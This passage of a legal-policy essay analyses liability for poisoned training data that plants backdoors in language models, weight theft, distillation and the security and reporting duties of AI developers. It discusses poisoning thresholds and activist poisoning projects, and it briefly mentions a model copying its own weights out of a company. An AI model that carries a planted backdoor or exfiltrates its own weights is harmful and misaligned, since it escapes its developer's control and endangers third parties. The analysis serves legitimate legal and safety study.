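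Suppose a web crawl contained 200 of the planted documents and a purchased collection contained 80. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, attacks with 100 documents failed and attacks with 250 worked. The attack would probably have failed without the crawl, because only 80 documents would have remained. Removing the purchased collection instead would have left 200, and the experiments do not show whether that is enough. An expert also could not safely apply these numbers to another model or behaviour. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without one of the datasets, which could cost far more than the photographs.

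If each dataset contained 300 planted documents, either could have been enough alone, and each seller could argue that removing its data would have changed nothing. Minnesota's highest court dealt with this problem in 1920, in a case where a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire before burning a man's property. It held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material part of the cause, even if the other fire would have done the same damage.

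If only one dataset contained the poison and nobody can tell which, *Summers v. Tice* (1948) is a closer precedent. Two hunters fired carelessly towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he could not prove whose it was. California's highest court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet was not his. German law has a similar rule. But both hunters had been careless, while a company that copied a public forum may have done nothing wrong.

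The PLD's time limits do not depend on when the text was planted. The family has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. For an agent sold in 2028, they could start a claim over the photographs until 2038.

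### Whether publishing poisoned text is a crime

If someone posts poisoned text on their own website and a developer's web-copying program, called a crawler, collects it, the person who posted it has not entered anyone else's computer. Computer crime laws that depend on unauthorised access therefore do not apply.

But the CFAA also has an offence that does not require access. It covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage to a protected computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that a backdoor damages a model by impairing its integrity. The publisher could reply that the crawler caused the transmission by requesting the page. No court appears to have applied the provision to training data.

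An English case about email suggests how a court might treat poisoned training data. In 2004 a teenager who had lost his job sent his former employer about five million emails, then argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving emails. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court held that this implied consent did not cover emails sent to disrupt the system. A developer that collects text from the whole web could similarly argue that it never consented to text meant to corrupt its model. However, the teenager sent the emails himself, while someone who publishes poisoned text online leaves it for the developer's crawler to collect. EU law requires member states to punish people who seriously hinder a computer system by feeding it data without right, but making a model slightly less accurate may not count as serious hindrance.

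Intent may be easy to prove against some activists. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where crawlers will find them. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

The law is simpler for the seller who invented crash tests. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement counts even if someone submits it to a machine, so it might not matter that he was trying to deceive a chatbot. A prosecutor would have to prove that he was dishonest and meant to gain from the false statement. Consumer law in the EU, the UK and the United States also forbids businesses from posting fake reviews.

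### Artists who alter their images

Some artists alter their pictures before putting them online. Researchers at the University of Chicago have released two free tools for this. Glaze makes it harder for a model to imitate an artist's style. Nightshade can make a model learn the wrong thing, so that it draws a cat when a user asks for a dog. People notice little difference in the altered pictures.

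The artists have a good case. They are changing their own work, and the change does nothing unless somebody trains a model on that work. EU copyright law lets them reserve their rights against commercial data mining, and a developer that ignores a valid reservation has weak grounds to complain about what it copied. Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed images more expensive, not to break models. If a court accepted that, it would be hard to prove the intent to cause damage that the CFAA requires.

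The main objection is that poisoning may harm other people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". A badly drawn cat is harmless, but a programmer who uses a model trained on Poison Fountain's faulty code could build the errors into a hospital's software. Poisoned pictures may also end up in datasets that researchers use lawfully. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that models are often easy to manipulate but doubts that poisoning is a real form of resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

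The law has long limited how people may protect their property. In the 1820s a man near Bristol lost valuable tulips to a thief and set a spring gun in his walled garden without a warning sign. A youth who climbed in to fetch a neighbour's peahen set it off and was badly injured. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the court held the owner liable, partly because he had given no warning and meant to hurt whoever came in. An altered picture is much less dangerous than a gun, and courts are slower to compensate a developer's financial loss than a physical injury. But an artist who states on her website that her images are altered and that crawlers may not copy them would be in a stronger position than one who hides the alteration and hopes it does damage.

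## Who must guard model weights, and who is harmed when they are stolen

Suppose a contractor copies a model's weights from a developer's office and sells them to a criminal gang. The developer has lost control of a model that cost it hundreds of millions of euros to train. A few months later, the gang removes the model's safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital has to postpone an operation, and the delay leaves a patient disabled. The developer has several claims against the contractor. The patient can sue the gang if anyone finds it, but it is much less clear that she can sue the developer.

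Most of the law on stolen weights protects the developer. The rules that protect everyone else are newer and apply to only a few companies.

### What protects the owner

Trade secret law fits model weights best. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. American owners can sue under a 2016 federal statute, and stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime. An EU directive from the same year gives owners similar civil claims.

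In 2009 Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied code from the bank's high-speed trading system before leaving for a new job. A federal appeals court threw out his conviction in 2012, partly because the federal trade secret statute covered only products made for the market, and Goldman did not intend to sell its system. Congress widened the statute that December. Before the change, it might not have covered the theft of model weights from a developer that sells access to a model but never the model itself.

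Trade secret protection can end once the secret becomes public. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Meta could pursue whoever leaked the file, but people who later downloaded it from a public site could argue that it was no longer secret.

Meta relied on copyright instead when it asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a program that helped people download the weights. No court ruled on whether copyright covers weights, and the answer is still uncertain. American copyright protects only the work of human authors, and although engineers choose the training data and write the training program, the program sets the weights. The UK's 1988 copyright statute protects some works that a computer generates without a human author, but weights would still have to count as a literary work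 or another kind of work listed in the statute.

The CFAA covers an outsider who breaks in to take the file, but it is less useful against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. A contractor whose job included opening the weights file could make the same argument.

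English law has no specific offence of stealing a trade secret. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a Liverpool student obtained an exam paper before the exam, intending to return it. The court held that he had not stolen the information in it, because information is not property. Prosecutors would therefore have to charge a contractor who took model weights with fraud or an offence under the Computer Misuse Act.

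Contracts bind the contractor, the developer's employees and any customer who hosts the model. They don't bind the gang, which signed nothing.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The closest thing to a decided case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took designs rather than weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models.

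Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding copied the documents into a note-taking app and saved them as PDFs. While he was in China working on his own start-up, a former intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had presented the start-up to investors in China.

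His lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts.

A developer should usually find it easier to prove that it kept its weights secret, because far fewer people need the file. But the verdict also suggests that this test demands little. A company can keep its legal claim even if a determined gang could defeat its security. If it does too little to protect the weights, it loses the claim but faces no other penalty under trade secret law.

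Seven of the counts were for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the seven theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In June, he had written that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports.

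Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has also sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

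The case shows that prosecutors can convict an insider who copies AI secrets, even without proof that he used or sold them. Google was the victim and a witness, so the court did not have to consider whether it owed anyone better security.

### Why distillation is harder to stop

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It does this through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

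| Law | Copying the weights | Training on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Strong, if the owner guarded them and they are still secret | Disputed; a customer may study a product it obtained lawfully, but deception can make this unlawful |
| Copyright | Undecided | Weak; the answers may have no human author, and developers usually give customers their rights in them |
| CFAA | Strong against outsiders, doubtful against insiders with access | Doubtful against an account holder; stronger if somebody used stolen login details |
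| Contract | Binds employees, contractors and customers who signed | The most direct claim, because the terms forbid it, but hard to enforce against a foreign company using false names |

It is hard for the developer to bring a trade secret claim because it sells the model's answers. A trade secret owner normally cannot complain when a customer works out a secret from something it bought, and American and EU law both expressly allow this kind of reverse engineering.

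*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) gives developers some hope. A competitor had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even if anyone could look up a single quote. Using thousands of false accounts to collect a model's answers seems at least as improper as using a bot. But the quotes were pieces of the database, while a model's answers only help a rival build a model that behaves similarly.

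The American government treats distillation as a security problem. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill from October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on countering distillation. Guidance could help developers detect suspicious accounts, but it wouldn't by itself give them a new legal claim against a company that trained on their models' answers.

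Distillation can also endanger the public, because the rival may leave out the original model's safeguards. Duties to guard weights do little to prevent this, since the weights never leave the developer's servers.

### Who has to secure the weights

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act's preamble mentions theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases, but does not specify how much protection is adequate.

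A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers that sign it must decide which attackers their security should withstand, including at least outside criminals and disloyal insiders. They must encrypt the weights, limit who can reach them, and keep a register of every device and location that holds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

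The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is sensible for protecting the public, because a thief gains little that he could not get for free, but the owner may still lose a lot of money.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead requires a large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" from people inside and outside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for that security, but the developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with weak security may therefore still comply with the law if its framework promises little.

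"Unreleased" is better read as covering weights that people outside the company cannot yet download. A developer might say that it released a model when it put the model on its website, but customers who only type questions there never receive the file.

New York's law is similar. The governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle security, which may make vague frameworks harder to defend.

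| | AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Presumed to apply above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Who must address security | Every developer of such a model | Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
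| What they must do | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The thresholds leave out many useful models. Training is commonly estimated to take about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below all three thresholds. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would use about 3.6 × 10²⁵. The EU would presume that its developer must secure it, but the two states would not require a framework. The Commission can also designate smaller models that are unusually capable.

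California requires a developer above the American computing threshold to report serious incidents even if it is below the revenue threshold, but the penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers.

Below the thresholds, developers have only general duties. A developer that counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 must secure its own systems, and the directive fits a break-in to copy weights much better than it fits a hijacked assistant. The GDPR may also apply. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people can sometimes extract the data from it. If a model that isn't anonymous is stolen, the theft could be a breach that entitles the people in the training data to compensation. The GDPR would not help the hospital patient, because her injury is unrelated to her data.

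### When a developer must report a theft

SB 53 requires unauthorised access to model weights, or copying of them, to be reported only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or leads to harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. Such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If a gang used a stolen model to take $50 million from pensioners, SB 53 would not require the theft of the weights to be reported.

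The developer has 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. If the contractor takes the file in March and the gang attacks the hospital in October, California may not receive a report for seven months. It may never receive one, because the developer might not learn that the gang used its model.

Read literally, the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger doesn't require earlier reporting either, because a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone. On that reading, a developer that knows criminals have a dangerous model doesn't have to tell anyone under this law until someone is hurt.

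SB 53's whistleblower rules use a wider definition, which also counts a theft that only damages property. That definition helps determine which employees are protected but doesn't change what the company must report.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's original bill went further, treating theft of weights as a reportable incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's injury condition but will give developers 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days.

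EU law is less clear on whether stolen weights must be reported. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which the Act defines by their consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. A theft that has caused no such harm yet might not qualify. Under the Code of Practice, however, signatories are expected to report stolen weights within five days, even if the model copied its own weights out of the company.

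These differences matter because early warning is one of the few things that could help strangers after a theft. The developer cannot disable the stolen copy, but a hospital that knows what the gang has might patch its systems sooner. Congress could also change the American rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws.

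### Export controls

The United States has also tried to keep weights away from foreign rivals through export law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to send the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

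The department can still tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. It did this in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Export controls like these cover what a company chooses to send abroad. If the contractor carries the weights to another country on a drive, he, not the developer, has exported them without a licence, however badly the developer guarded the file.

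There are two partial exceptions, though neither gives a victim a legal claim. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export even inside the United States, so a company with controlled weights would have to restrict which employees could open them. The January 2025 rule also set security standards for some foreign data centres seeking large numbers of advanced chips, but those standards were a condition of approval and ended with the rule.

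### What a developer owes a stranger

None of these laws gives the hospital patient an express right to compensation. New York's law bars private lawsuits over violations and lets a developer argue that someone else, such as the thief, was responsible. Both states' laws leave existing legal rights intact, so the patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

Product liability is unlikely to help her. The model worked as designed, and the PLD lets a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, a defence well suited to a stolen copy.

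Her best argument is that the developer could foresee what happened. Developers say publicly that criminals and governments want their weights, and they test what malicious users could do with a model. California's legislators found that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm if it is not developed carefully, and wrote that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". A developer that has assessed its model as dangerous would struggle to argue that it did not foresee a dangerous use.

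The developer would answer that it didn't control the gang, didn't choose the hospital, and couldn't stop the attack or withdraw the model. Courts generally don't hold people responsible for strangers' crimes, even foreseeable ones. A kitchen shop, for example, generally isn't responsible when someone uses one of its knives to hurt a person, even though it knows this may eventually happen.

But the patient's complaint is about what the developer did before the theft, when it had complete control of the file. The developer could do nothing afterwards, which is a reason to expect more care beforehand. It is harder to decide how much the contractor's theft, the sale to the gang and the gang's attack weaken the connection between poor security and her injury.

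Courts have faced similar questions about stolen vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's highest court held that a woman who had left her key in her car was not liable to a man the thief ran into. The next year, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court reached the opposite result about a bulldozer. Young men who had been drinking started it one night, couldn't stop it and jumped off, and it crashed through a house. The court thought a bulldozer in untrained hands was so dangerous that its owners had to take reasonable care to stop strangers from starting it.

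A model that can do little more than summarise emails is more like the car, while one that can break into a hospital's network is more like the bulldozer, at least if criminals can't download a free model that does the same.

The closest case is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from letters containing anthrax spores that were mailed in 2001. The letters killed five people, including Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida. His widow sued the federal government and a private laboratory, alleging that poor security had let someone take the material. Florida's highest court held that a laboratory handling such dangerous material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent people from taking and spreading it. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011.

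Stolen model weights resemble stolen anthrax in some ways. Somebody inside a laboratory can take a tiny sample of anthrax and grow more, just as a thief can copy a file endlessly, and the laboratory cannot get it back. The people at risk are also strangers who have no way to protect themselves. But an ordinary criminal can do little with anthrax except hurt people, while most uses of a language model are harmless, so a court might limit the anthrax ruling to materials that are dangerous in themselves.

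A case about a stolen gun shows how the patient could lose even if the developer owed her a duty. In 2015 a federal ranger left a loaded pistol in a car in San Francisco, and a thief took it. Four days later another man, who said he had found the gun by chance, fired it on a pier and killed Kate Steinle. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the ranger's carelessness was too remotely connected to her death for the government to be liable. A court could well decide the same about weights that pass from a contractor to a dealer and then to a gang over several months. The patient could reply that each of those people wanted the model for the purpose that made it dangerous, whereas the shooting involved a good deal of chance.

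English courts are more cautious about imposing liability. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked outside a pub with the key inside. Somebody took it and killed a cyclist, and the Court of Appeal held that the company was not liable. An earlier judgment by Lord Goff allowed for exceptions, such as a villager who stores fireworks in an unlocked shed where boys are known to play. A lawyer for the patient would argue that the weights, like the fireworks, are dangerous to leave unsecured.

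Under German law, if someone takes a vehicle without permission and has an accident, the vehicle's keeper is liable if the keeper's own fault made the taking possible. Under a similar rule for the most capable models, the patient would not have to argue that a duty existed, but would still have to prove poor security.

### How much security is reasonable

If a court accepted that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, it would have to decide how a careful developer protects its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. They also set out five levels of security, and thought it would take years of further work to stop the most determined operations by the most capable states.

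Developers have since adopted some of the measures that study recommended. In May 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including a second person's approval for sensitive access and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It said the controls were meant to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing, but not the most sophisticated attackers or insiders. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they protect model weights, so a claimant can compare companies' promises.

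The limit on outgoing data slows theft because weights are so large. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a one-terabyte file. Sending it at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A developer without any such limit might look like the tug owner without a radio. The limit would not stop a contractor who can plug in a drive, so a careful developer would also have to control physical access.

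A developer that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service could argue that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the theft. That argument is much weaker if the thief was a contractor who carried the weights out on a drive.

Liability would also give developers a reason to spend more on security. Suppose better security would cost €30 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a theft from 3% to 1%. If a theft would cost the developer €200 million in lost business, the improvement saves it an average of €4 million a year and isn't worth buying. If a theft would also cost strangers €2 billion, the total saving is €44 million a year. Trade secret law gives the developer a reason to consider only its own losses.

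The main objection is that the second figure may be too high. If the gang could have carried out the same attack with a model that anyone can download, the theft made no difference to the patient, and the developer should not pay. As free models improve, a stolen model stays especially dangerous for less time. The patient would have to show that the gang needed the stolen model on the day of the attack.

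The pensioners have an even weaker case, because their loss is purely financial and the free models can write a convincing scam.

Proof would also be harder than in the anthrax case, where investigators used genetic markers to link the spores in the letters to a flask in an army laboratory. Unless the police seized the gang's computers, the patient might never find out that the model was stolen or whom to sue.
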